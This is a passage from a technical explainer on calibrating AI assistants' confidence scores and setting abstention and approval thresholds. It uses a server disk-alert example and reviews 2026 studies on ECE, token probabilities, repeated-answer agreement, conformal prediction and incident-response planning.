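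The problem affects even Jev, a model its developer trained to return calibrated probabilities instead of text. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested how well it detected ten kinds of failure, including unsupported claims, in the output of five small models. Jev ranked the outputs well, with a median AUC of 0.886. But its average probability often differed from the true share of failures, so a threshold of 0.5 flagged too few outputs on some benchmarks. Guo and colleagues recommend fitting the threshold on ten labelled examples from each new setting, though this slightly worsened results on the benchmarks with the most reliable labels.

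A supported action can also be wrong for the case at hand. If the disk alert fires again an hour after a colleague compressed the old application logs, advice to compress them still gets a high grounding score, but the right step is now to call the storage team. Joren and colleagues found a similar problem when they examined answers that their grader had marked wrong even though the passages contained enough information. In some cases the passages disagreed with the accepted answer, so the grader rejected an answer that followed them.

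Before measuring confidence, an operator has to decide what the score should predict. If it should predict whether an action is right for the case, someone has to label past recommendations as right or wrong based on the server's state at the time.

### Comparing scores with outcomes

Suppose the company has 400 past recommendations with confidence scores, and an engineer has labelled each one right or wrong. The company uses 200 of them to correct the scores and holds back the other 200 to test the correction. All the numbers are invented.

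| Original score | Cases used to correct | Average score | Share right | Corrected score | Held-out cases | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.69 | 40 | 0.60 | 45% | 0.45 | 50 | 42% |
| 0.70–0.89 | 60 | 0.80 | 60% | 0.60 | 60 | 65% |
| 0.90–1.00 | 100 | 0.95 | 75% | 0.75 | 90 | 72% |

The original scores are too high in every row, or bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and outcome, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

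$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar p_b - \bar y_b\rvert = \frac{40}{200}(0.15)+\frac{60}{200}(0.20)+\frac{100}{200}(0.20) = 0.19.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin $b$, $n$ is the total, $\bar p_b$ is the bin's average score and $\bar y_b$ is the share of its cases that were right. A simple correction replaces each score with the share of cases in its bin that were right. The corrected scores fit the first 200 cases perfectly because they were computed from those cases, so only the held-out cases provide a fair test. On the held-out cases, the ECE falls substantially, to about 0.035.

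Replacing scores bin by bin discards any ranking within a bin. Platt scaling avoids this by fitting a smooth S-shaped curve from old scores to new ones, which normally keeps the recommendations in the same order.

ECE also depends on where the bins begin and end, since scores that are too high can cancel out scores that are too low in the same bin. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore relies mainly on the Brier score, the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right.

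Well-calibrated confidence scores don't always rank right answers above wrong ones. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, give the example of a model that is right half the time and gets a confidence of 0.5 for every answer. Its ECE is zero, but its AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing, because identical scores can't be used to tell which answers are wrong and should be blocked.

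In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex review 100 software fixes it had written. On average, it estimated a 73% chance of success, but only 35% of the fixes worked. Platt scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.01. But the AUC, which measures how well the scores separate working fixes from failed ones, was only 0.58, and rescaling can't improve it. The corrected scores were probably close to 35% for almost every fix, which is accurate on average but of little use for deciding which fixes to stop.

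Calibration can be repaired with labelled cases, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. Poor ranking needs a better signal.

### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

The product of token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, so many systems use $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$, the geometric mean over the answer's $T$ tokens. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that sequence probability is the only confidence signal available without asking the model for one or interpreting its behaviour. Many commercial services don't reveal it, though.

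Averaging token probabilities across a command can hide a low probability for a token such as "delete" or "3", because the required format makes most of the other tokens nearly certain. Ye and colleagues found an average token probability of 0.97 in tool calls, compared with 0.71 in answers to ordinary questions.

In tests of eight models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters, the product of the token probabilities had an AUC of 0.76 for telling correct calls from incorrect ones, better than several methods that needed extra model runs. Counting only the tokens that determined part of the call, such as the function, a setting or its value, left the ranking about the same but reduced the calibration error from 0.147 to 0.091. Withholding the 30% of calls with the lowest scores raised accuracy from 79% to 86% on tasks that required several calls and a choice of functions.

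The same answer can get very different confidence scores after different prompts. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and computed their token probabilities in two settings. After the bare question, the average score was 0.149 and the AUC was 0.568. After the prompt that had originally produced the answers, the average score was 0.732 and the AUC was 0.757. The confidence that the models stated in words had an AUC of 0.702, which was better than token probability in the first setting and worse in the second. An operator should therefore compute the score after the exact prompt the assistant uses, and recalibrate if the prompt changes.

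Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reasoning on and off. Higher answer probabilities went with right answers when reasoning was off, but with wrong answers when it was on. A company that turned on reasoning but kept its old calibration could therefore place the most confidence in the recommendations most likely to be wrong.

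Token probabilities also miss cases where a model assigns high probability to a tool call it shouldn't make. *T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang et al., 2026) describes a request for the area of a triangle when the only tool available was a body-mass-index calculator. Gemma-3-4B called the calculator and entered the triangle's height as a person's height, with too little uncertainty to trigger a warning.

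One proposed method combines token uncertainty with a measure of whether the tool fits the request, read from the network's internal activity. When each method was allowed to block 5% of necessary calls, token uncertainty alone stopped 35% of inappropriate calls and the combined method stopped 52%. On a second benchmark, where models had to choose among plugins, the combined method stopped only 17%. It also needs access to the network's internals, so it suits open models better than commercial services.

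### Confidence stated in words

The easiest method is to ask the model for a number, such as "How likely is this recommendation to be right, from 0 to 100?" This works with any model, and people can read the result directly. But stated confidence can be badly calibrated even when the same model's token probabilities are not.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 frontier models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103, about level with the one human tester. A person who guessed at random and always stated 25% would expect a score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The best models can evidently state useful confidence on short questions, though a test of this size can't separate models whose scores are close.

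Results for actions are much worse. In Kaddour and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Pro estimated on average that its fixes had a 77% chance of working, but 22% worked. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61%, and 27% of its fixes worked. Their AUCs were 0.51 and 0.55. These tasks were harder than quiz questions and often required changes to several files. A fix can look sensible line by line but miss something elsewhere. A server procedure can fail in the same way if, for example, another program still reads the files the assistant proposes to remove.

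Retrieved documents may add to the overconfidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng et al., 2026) compared a small Qwen model's confidence in its wrong answers with and without tools. On one set of factual questions, this confidence averaged 0.88 without search and 0.95 after the model was trained to use search. On one set of competition mathematics problems, training it to run code lowered the average from 0.97 to 0.87. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback, since a failed program returns an error, while a search almost always returns something plausible. An assistant that answers from runbooks resembles the search case. The experiment used only one 3-billion-parameter model, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

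Training can make an agent's stated confidence more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on simulated household tasks. At each step, the agent estimated how likely it was to complete the whole task, and it was rewarded when its estimates matched the outcome. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, without harming its success rate. The agent mainly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, and was worse at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task.

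Part of such an improvement can come from knowing how far along a task is. In Hathidara's tests on recorded tasks, training raised the AUC in all three simulated environments, to between 0.68 and 0.85, but a simple predictor using only the step number and output length did better in two of them. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline based on the step number. Pooling early and late steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task.

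Lin and colleagues also show that calibrated confidence in each step of a procedure doesn't give calibrated confidence in the whole procedure, because its chance of success depends partly on how often the steps fail together. An operator who wants calibrated confidence in a procedure has to compare confidence scores with the outcomes of whole procedures.

### Agreement among repeated answers

A system can also put the same question to a model several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and measure how often the answers agree. It first has to recognise answers that differ only in wording. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, do this as follows:

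1. Sample ten answers.
2. Compare each answer with the groups formed so far, using an entailment model.
3. Add it to a group if it and a member of that group each entail the other. Otherwise, start a new group.
4. Use the size of an answer's group as the confidence in that answer.

"Compress application logs over a week old" and "gzip application logs older than 7 days" would fall into one group. If seven of ten answers recommend compression, two recommend calling the storage team and one recommends deleting transaction logs, the deletion gets a confidence of 0.1.

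Semantic entropy summarises the spread of all ten answers in one number. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the entropy is $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is about 0.80 in this example. It is zero if all ten answers agree.

Ye and colleagues found that entailment models grouped tool calls badly. A program that read each call and grouped those with the same function and settings, regardless of order, worked better. Even with better grouping, semantic entropy didn't clearly beat token probability, because the repeated calls were often the same and left little to compare. In incident response, a system can also compare the outcomes that a model predicts for its actions.

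Agreement measures how consistently a model gives an answer, but the model can be consistently wrong. The repeated answers come from the same network and usually the same passages, so they can all contain the same mistake. If the search returns an old runbook that allows engineers to delete transaction logs, all ten answers may recommend doing so. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows that a wrong answer can get high agreement only if the errors concentrate on it. If the errors split evenly among three wrong answers, none can get more than a third of the votes, and any answer with a larger share must be right. The measured errors were much more concentrated than that.

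In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had GPT-5, working as a coding agent, try to fix 50 software bugs five times each. For 19 of them, it submitted a fix every time and every fix failed. The failed fixes for the same bug were far more alike than fixes for unrelated bugs, which suggests that the agent kept misreading the problem in the same way. All four models that Mehta tested failed on every attempt at eight of the bugs.

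Reasoning seems to make a model's wrong answers to the same problem more alike. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers would match, using the same Qwen3 models. Switching on reasoning raised that chance in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks. On one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger. The models also made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so voting among repeated answers didn't become less useful overall. But an operator has less reason to rely on disagreement between answers to reveal the mistakes that remain. Althoubi cites an earlier study by Tan and colleagues in which semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples, but only 0.46 for errors that every sample repeated.

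Pooling answers from several different models can help. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) found that repeated answers from each of two small models often agreed even when the programs were wrong, and that pooling answers from different models greatly reduced this false agreement. But different models can share mistakes. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three frontier models to predict, before any work began, whether coding tasks would succeed, all three agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) also cites evidence that confident errors recur across models from different providers.

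For the disk alert, varying the evidence may be more informative than sampling again from the same passages. The system could repeat the search with different words or remove the older of two runbooks, then check whether the recommendation changes.

### A second model's judgement

Another model, or a fresh run of the same one, can estimate whether a recommendation is right. A common method, P(True), shows a model the proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the reply "true". When Ye and colleagues had models judge their own tool calls this way, the method had an AUC of 0.68, lower than the AUC obtained from the token probabilities of the original calls.

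The wording of the request can greatly affect a reviewer's confidence. A reviewer asked whether a command is correct may look for signs that it is, such as a familiar format or a sensible explanation. Kaddour and colleagues compared this kind of review with one in which the model was told to look for bugs first. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a plausible one-line fix an 85% chance of success, but the fix failed. The reviewer told to look for bugs had found that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

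Across all 100 tasks, asking the models to look for bugs lowered Claude Opus 4.5's ECE from 0.37 to 0.24. Its AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, but that gain was not statistically significant. GPT-5.2-Codex also became less overconfident, but its ranking didn't improve, so the new prompt had only lowered its scores overall. Platt scaling was a better way to lower them, and the bug-hunting review cost about twice as much.

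GPT-5.2-Codex also rated its own fixes 23 percentage points higher than those from other models, which is a reason to have a different model review them. Switching models won't always remove the bias, since Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's fixes higher than its own. For the disk advice, a reviewer should receive the runbook, the server's current state, and a request to find any way the command could lose data.

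### Combining confidence with sufficient context

Checking whether the retrieved passages contain enough information to answer the question also helps measure confidence, but only to a limited extent, because it doesn't evaluate the recommendation itself. If the search finds the disk runbook, the context is sufficient whether the assistant recommends compressing application logs or deleting transaction logs.

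Joren and colleagues therefore combine sufficiency with the model's confidence:

1. Get a confidence score. For Gemini and GPT, they asked for the two most likely answers with a probability for each, and kept the more probable one. For Gemma, they sampled 20 answers and had the model judge repeatedly whether they were correct.
2. Have a smaller model label the passages as sufficient or insufficient. It reads them in chunks and labels the whole set sufficient if any chunk is.
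3. Use labelled past answers to fit a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns the two signals into a predicted chance of error.
4. Abstain when the resulting score falls on the wrong side of a chosen threshold.

Written as the chance of being right, with confidence $c$ and a sufficiency label $s$ of 1 or 0, the formula is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + w_1 c + w_2 s)}}.$$

The past answers determine $b$, $w_1$ and $w_2$. Suppose they are −2, 3 and 1.5. A recommendation with a confidence of 0.9 then gets a combined score of 0.90 if the context is sufficient and 0.67 if it isn't. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant would show the recommendation only in the first case.

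The method raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10% compared with using confidence alone. The gains were largest on HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining facts from several passages. They exceeded 10% for Gemma 27B when it answered only the questions it was most confident about, and 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. On a harder set, where Gemma got only 18.4% of the questions right, the fitted weight on sufficiency was zero and the method brought no gain. Joren and colleagues conclude that the model must already be reasonably accurate for the method to help, because confidence alone predicts most of a less accurate model's errors.

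These results are for older models answering factual questions. For recommended actions, an operator could add other signals to the formula, such as the lowest grounding score among the parts, but more signals don't always help. Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals on mathematics problems and found no gain on other benchmarks. Fitting also requires examples of bad recommendations. Malagnino and colleagues avoided the need for examples by putting three signals on a common scale and weighting them equally. This is a reasonable start for a company with few recorded mistakes.

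A weighted formula also lets a high score on one signal offset a low score on another. With the invented weights above, a model that stated 100% confidence would get a combined score of 0.73 even if the search had missed the runbook. If an assistant may recommend only documented actions, insufficient context or a failed grounding check should block the recommendation, however confident the model is. The combined score can then be used to rank the recommendations that pass both checks.

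## Setting the threshold for showing or carrying out an action

To turn a confidence score into a decision, an operator needs a threshold, and the right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Let $p$ be the calibrated probability that a recommendation is right, $b$ the benefit if it is right, and $c$ the cost if it is wrong. Abstaining has a cost too, $a$, such as the time the storage team spends on an alert that the assistant could have handled. On average, recommending is worth $pb-(1-p)c$ and abstaining is worth $-a$, so recommending is better when

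$$pb-(1-p)c > -a, \quad\text{which rearranges to}\quad p > \frac{c-a}{b+c}.$$

Suppose the company measures outcomes in minutes of engineers' work. Good advice to compress some logs saves 10 minutes, bad advice takes 190 minutes to discover and undo, and abstaining loses 4 minutes. The assistant should then recommend compression only if it is more than $186/200 = 93\%$ likely to be right. For an irreversible action, such as deleting old backups where a procedure allows it, a mistake might lose 1,990 minutes, which would raise the threshold to $1986/2000$, or 99.3%.

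The time lost by abstaining affects the threshold much more for the reversible action. If the alert comes at night and having to wake someone raises the time lost from 4 minutes to 40, the threshold falls to 75% for compression but only to 97.5% for deletion.

The rule also requires $p$ to be calibrated. If recommendations scored at 0.95 are right only 75% of the time, as in the invented records above, each compression that the rule allows will lose 40 minutes on average, ten times as much as abstaining would.

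Kalai and colleagues' proposal for fairer benchmarks uses the same rule. They would instruct a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Putting $b=1$, $a=0$ and $c=t/(1-t)$ into the cost rule gives a threshold of $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. The paper prints 2 points for 75%, but that penalty would make it worth answering at any confidence above 67%.

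The formula can also be used in reverse, to set the penalty for wrong recommendations. Compared with abstaining, right advice about compression gains 14 minutes and wrong advice loses 186, about 13 times as much. A developer training an assistant for this job should therefore deduct about 13 points for a wrong recommendation for every point awarded for a right one. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence target in the prompt, so that the same model could require more confidence to recommend a deletion than to offer a harmless tip. To check whether a model adjusts its answers to the stated target, an operator can ask the same questions with several targets and compare the error rates.

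### Suggesting, asking for approval and acting

An assistant that makes a recommendation can usually show its advice and leave the work to the engineer, prepare a command and wait for approval, or run the command itself. People catch some mistakes in the first two cases, so a wrong recommendation does less harm on average, but a right one also saves less time. The table uses invented figures for a reversible action and still assumes that abstaining loses 4 minutes.

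| What the assistant does | Benefit if right | Average cost if wrong | Best choice when $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows its advice | 4 | 16 | 0.60 |
| Prepares the command and asks for approval | 7 | 43 | 0.90 |
| Runs the command | 10 | 190 | 0.98 |

The threshold for running the command rises from 0.93 to 0.98 when the assistant can ask for approval instead of abstaining. At $p=0.95$, running the command has an expected value of 0, which is better than abstaining (−4) but worse than asking for approval (4.5). An operator who compares each option only with abstaining will therefore let the assistant act alone too often. For an irreversible action with average losses of 160, 430 and 1,990, the thresholds are 0.95, 0.989 and 0.998, respectively.

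For the reversible action, the assistant would give the engineer a command to approve when the recommendation has a probability of 0.95. At 0.80, it would show only its advice and the runbook passage that supports it. Below 0.60, it would withhold the advice and either ask a question or pass the alert to the storage team. Deleting transaction logs stays blocked at any probability.

In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) automate the choice of what to do with a rejected action. Their software supervises agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing. One model scores the risk of each proposed action, and low-risk actions go ahead. A second model examines the rest, writes a reason, and decides whether to ask the user to confirm, have the agent reconsider, or stop. This avoids interrupting the user when the agent has just chosen the wrong button.

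All of these figures depend on how carefully people check. If engineers approve every command they are shown, each mistake takes up as much time as it would if the assistant acted alone, and asking for approval saves less time. The same reasoning applies to automatic checks, and Samani and Atkeson apply it to GPT-4's checks on plans for rearranging blocks. Those checks would have stopped only 7 of 45 invalid plans and wrongly stopped one of 55 valid ones. With the times assumed here for a reversible action, a check that weak would still save about 13 minutes of work per plan, because each mistake takes up so much time. If a mistake took up 20 minutes instead, the check would save about one minute per plan.

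### Choosing a threshold from past cases

The cost rule needs a probability, and a raw score such as the one from Amazon's grounding check isn't one. Conformal calibration can use raw scores. It chooses the cut-off from labelled past cases so that a stated error rate holds for new cases of the same kind. The guarantee holds even if good recommendations don't tend to score higher than bad ones, but the assistant will then abstain a great deal.

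One version limits how many bad recommendations get through:

1. Collect $n$ past recommendations that engineers have labelled as bad. Suppose there are 100.
2. Compute the confidence score of each one, exactly as the live system would.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Choose the share $\kappa$ of bad recommendations that may get through, such as 5%.
5. Calculate $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\kappa)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here $101\times 0.95 = 95.95$, so $k=96$.
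6. Use the 96th smallest score as the threshold, and let a new recommendation through only if it scores higher.

This works because the score of a new bad recommendation from the same source as the other 100 is equally likely to land in any of the 101 possible positions in the sorted list. Only 5 of those positions are above the 96th score, so the chance that the new recommendation passes the threshold is 5/101, just under 5%.

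The argument holds however the model works and whatever the score means, provided that old and new cases are exchangeable. This means that their order carries no information, so nobody could tell the new case from the old ones by its score. A change to the runbook can make this assumption false.

### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction, an established statistical method, to choose among the actions a language model proposes for a robot. The paper describes KnowNo as the first system to apply conformal prediction to planning with language. In the paper's example, a robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal.

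KnowNo has the model write four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and adds a fifth option, E, for anything not listed. It then asks the model which option is correct and reads the probability of each letter. This turns an open-ended plan into a single-token answer, which avoids penalising steps that take more words to describe.

To calibrate the cut-off, people label the correct option in several hundred past scenarios. The program records the probability the model gave each correct option and picks a cut-off that the correct option would reach in a chosen share of cases, such as 85%. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that reaches the cut-off. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

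For the full disk, the assistant might keep both "compress application logs" and "call the storage team". The engineer would then see both and could choose between them by saying whether the logs had already been compressed. The method guarantees that the list usually includes the right option, but not that every option on it is safe. "Delete transaction logs" could also appear unless a separate rule removes it first.

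Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo with PaLM-2L, a Google model of the time. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, which the robot only partly knew, with a target of completing 75% of trials. In the kitchen experiment, a mobile robot fetched and threw away objects, with a target of 85%. The "Simple Set" method keeps adding options until the model's uncorrected probabilities reach a chosen total. Ren and colleagues adjusted it to get the same share of plans right as KnowNo.

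| Experiment and method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food, no help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | never |

KnowNo met its targets for choosing the right plan and asked for less help than Simple Set. But in the kitchen the robot completed only 76% of tasks, against a target of 85%, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the plan it chooses, that the text given to the model describes all the relevant objects, and that the person answers correctly. The last assumption would fail if an engineer picked the wrong option from the assistant's list.

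A weaker model didn't lower KnowNo's success rate. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, KnowNo still chose the right plan in 87% of the kitchen scenarios, but it asked for help in 86% of them. Poor scores therefore reduce the share of cases the system can handle without help.

For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences. They score each sequence by the lowest probability the model gave to the correct option at any step, then apply the same cut-off to every step of a new task. This gives a guarantee for the whole task, which calibrating each step separately would not.

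The target covers all scenarios, including those where the robot asks for help, so in theory the failures could be concentrated in the cases it handles alone. A robot that asked for help in two thirds of scenarios and failed in 15% overall could fail in up to 45% of the cases it handled alone. Nothing suggests that KnowNo came close to this, but an operator who cares mainly about unaided actions would need to measure the failure rate for those actions separately.

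### Abstaining during incident response

The disk example is closer to incident response, where a security team contains a cyberattack and restores the affected systems. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, first tried to reduce bad advice without letting the model abstain. They trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 68,000 incidents paired with responses, and gave it current information about threats. At each step the model proposed three actions and simulated the recovery after each one, and the system chose the action with the shortest predicted recovery.

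They evaluated it on 25 incidents from four public datasets, counting the actions needed to recover and adding one for each action with unnecessary steps. The full system needed 13.5 actions on average, compared with 14.7 without retrieval, 20.9 without simulation, and 25.7 without the special training. Removing retrieval, the usual remedy for unsupported advice, therefore slowed recovery the least.

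The method also came with a limit on bad actions, which shows how little a small test can establish. If the tester samples $L$ actions and finds that a share $\bar h$ are bad, the true share $h$ satisfies

$$P(h \ge \bar h + \epsilon) \le e^{-2\epsilon^2 L}.$$

With 30 samples, the number used in the paper, and 99% confidence, $\epsilon$ is about 0.28. So even if all 30 actions were good, the true share of bad ones could still be 28%. Hammar and colleagues get a lower limit by generating several candidates, because the simulation can reject a bad one as long as another is good. If the candidates fail independently, the chance that three are all bad is $0.28^3$, or about 2%. But the measured rate fell roughly linearly as they added candidates, much more slowly than this formula predicts. They attribute the gap to too few simulations. Shared mistakes among the candidates, which are common in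 repeated answers from one model, would also produce this gap. Hammar and colleagues advise having people validate the actions before execution in most cases.

In a follow-up, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, added a threshold. The model again proposes three actions and predicts how much time, counted in further actions, the recovery will take after each. If the predictions disagree, the system treats this as a sign that the model is confused. For $N$ candidates with predictions $T^i$ and average $\bar T$, the consistency score is

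$$\lambda = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(T^i-\bar T)^2\right), \qquad \beta = 0.9.$$

The score is 1 if all the predictions are equal and approaches 0 as they spread out. If the score is above the threshold, the system chooses the action with the shortest predicted recovery. Otherwise, the system abstains and collects feedback, for instance by trying the action on a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network. It then adds the feedback to the prompt and generates three new candidates. In the experiments, the feedback was a written explanation of why the rejected action would or wouldn't have worked.

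To set the threshold, Hammar and colleagues collected 100 sets of candidate actions from which the system would have chosen a bad one. They checked the actions by hand. They allowed 5% of such cases to get through, which puts the threshold at the 96th smallest score, as in the steps above. They set the threshold at 0.9.

That threshold is very strict. The paper's own example of consistent predictions (10, 12 and 11 actions remaining) scores only 0.55 and would lead to abstention. Even 10, 10 and 11 would fail, with a score of 0.82. Whole-number predictions pass only if all three are identical.

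The share of hallucinated actions fell from 6% to 2% with abstention. The smaller model took 12.0 actions on average to recover, compared with 16.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three larger models. That comparison doesn't isolate the threshold's effect, since the smaller model also had special training, simulation and feedback. The system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests (1.13) were unnecessary.

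The drop to 2% is smaller than the 5% target might suggest. If 6% of proposals are bad and only 5% of those pass, bad actions should make up less than 1% of those issued, even if the threshold also blocks half of the good proposals. Retrying may explain part of the gap. Suppose the model misreads an incident and every proposal is wrong, with each having an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that one passes within five attempts is 23%. The feedback also changes the proposals, so later attempts differ from the 100 cases used for calibration. The test incidents may also have differed from those cases. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but anyone who lets an assistant retry should calibrate the threshold on the final result after all retries.

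Both papers call an action hallucinated if it makes no progress on the task, which the 2026 paper defines as not reducing the expected time remaining. Patching a vulnerability that doesn't exist and shutting down an unrelated server are both hallucinations. Neither definition depends on whether a document supports the action. In the full-disk example, three candidate actions that all deleted the transaction logs would probably have the same predicted time remaining and so get a perfect consistency score.

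Hammar and colleagues point out that the calibration method doesn't depend on this particular score. It doesn't depend on this definition either. To make the guarantee cover unsupported actions, a company could collect 100 recommendations that its engineers had marked as unsupported by the runbooks, and replace the consistency score with the lowest grounding score among each recommendation's parts.

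### Three different error rates

A promise of "at most 5% errors" can mean several things, depending on what the 5% is a share of. Hammar and colleagues limit the share of bad proposals that get through. An engineer reading the assistant's advice is more likely to want to know what share of the advice is bad. Let $\pi$ be the share of all proposals that are bad, $\kappa$ the share of bad ones that pass, and $g$ the share of good ones that pass. The share of issued actions that are bad is

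$$\frac{\pi\kappa}{\pi\kappa + (1-\pi)g}.$$

The table applies this to 1,000 proposals, with $\kappa=5\%$ and $g=80\%$.

| What the threshold limits | Method that limits it | If 100 of 1,000 proposals are bad | If 600 of 1,000 are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bad proposals that get through | Hammar and colleagues | 5 of 100 (5%) | 30 of 600 (5%) |
| Share of all proposals that are bad and get through | Feng and colleagues | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
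| Share of issued actions that are bad | Dong and Shinnou | 5 of 725 (0.7%) | 30 of 350 (8.6%) |

The 5% guarantee holds in both columns, but in the second an engineer would find that about one issued action in twelve was bad.

Feng and colleagues calibrate the second rate. With $n$ labelled past actions, they choose the most permissive threshold at which

$$\frac{(\text{number both harmful and allowed}) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

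The paper describes a budget of $\alpha = 1\%$ as meaning that no more than 1% of the agent's autonomous actions are harmful. But the formula divides by all proposals, including blocked ones. If the agent carries out only a fifth of what it proposes, up to 5% of the actions it carries out could be harmful without exceeding the budget. If well under 1% of its proposals are harmful to begin with, the threshold may not block anything.

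Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, limit the third rate, the one closest to what a reader of the advice experiences. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a list of $K$ possible thresholds before looking at the labelled cases.
2. For each threshold, count how many past answers it would have accepted and how many of those were wrong.
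3. Calculate an upper limit on the true error rate, allowing for chance. The Clopper–Pearson formula, a standard one for proportions, gives an exact limit.
4. Keep the thresholds whose upper limit is no higher than the target, and use the one that accepts the most answers.
5. If none qualifies, report that the target is unattainable.

Suppose a threshold would have accepted 200 past recommendations, of which 4 were wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but the upper limit on the true rate is about 4.5% at 95% confidence. If this is the only candidate threshold, it meets a 5% target. If the operator tries ten thresholds, one of them could meet the target by luck, so the method requires 99.5% confidence for each. The limit then rises to about 6%, and this threshold no longer meets the target.

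Anyone implementing the method should follow the theorem rather than the printed algorithm. The proof doesn't cover the algorithm, because it takes its candidate thresholds from the labelled cases themselves and omits the correction for trying several thresholds. Dong and Shinnou report that errors among accepted answers stayed within the targets in tests with seven models on question-answering benchmarks.

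An operator can set the threshold by limiting the share of bad proposals that get through. This limit still holds when the assistant starts making more or fewer mistakes, as long as the bad proposals resemble earlier ones. The share of issued actions that are bad changes in that case, so limiting it instead isn't always the better choice. The operator can estimate the share of bad actions that engineers see by tracking what fraction of all proposals are bad.

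### How many labelled cases a target needs

With 100 bad cases, no threshold can guarantee that fewer than about 1% of bad recommendations get through. The strictest threshold the data can support is the highest of the 100 scores, and a new bad recommendation has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring above it. For a smaller target, step 5 calls for the 101st score in a list of 100, so the method can meet the target only by abstaining every time. In general, with $n$ bad cases, the smallest target that still allows any recommendations through is $1/(n+1)$.

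A target of 0.2% would therefore need at least 499 bad cases. If 6% of an assistant's proposals are bad, a company would have to label more than 8,000 proposals to find that many. The third rate is no easier to certify at this level. Even if the assistant made no mistakes, the company would need 299 issued recommendations to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are bad, and 1,497 to show that fewer than 0.2% are. The 0.998 threshold for running an irreversible command corresponds to an error rate of 0.2%, so few companies will have enough evidence to let an assistant run one without approval.

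Small samples also make the guarantee less dependable. The 5% is an average over all the sets of 100 cases that the operator might have collected. Some sets give a threshold that is too low, and about one in twenty would let through at least 9% of bad recommendations. Ren and colleagues deal with this by aiming for a lower failure rate than they need. With 400 calibration cases, their formula requires them to aim for about 11% to be 99% sure of staying below 15%.

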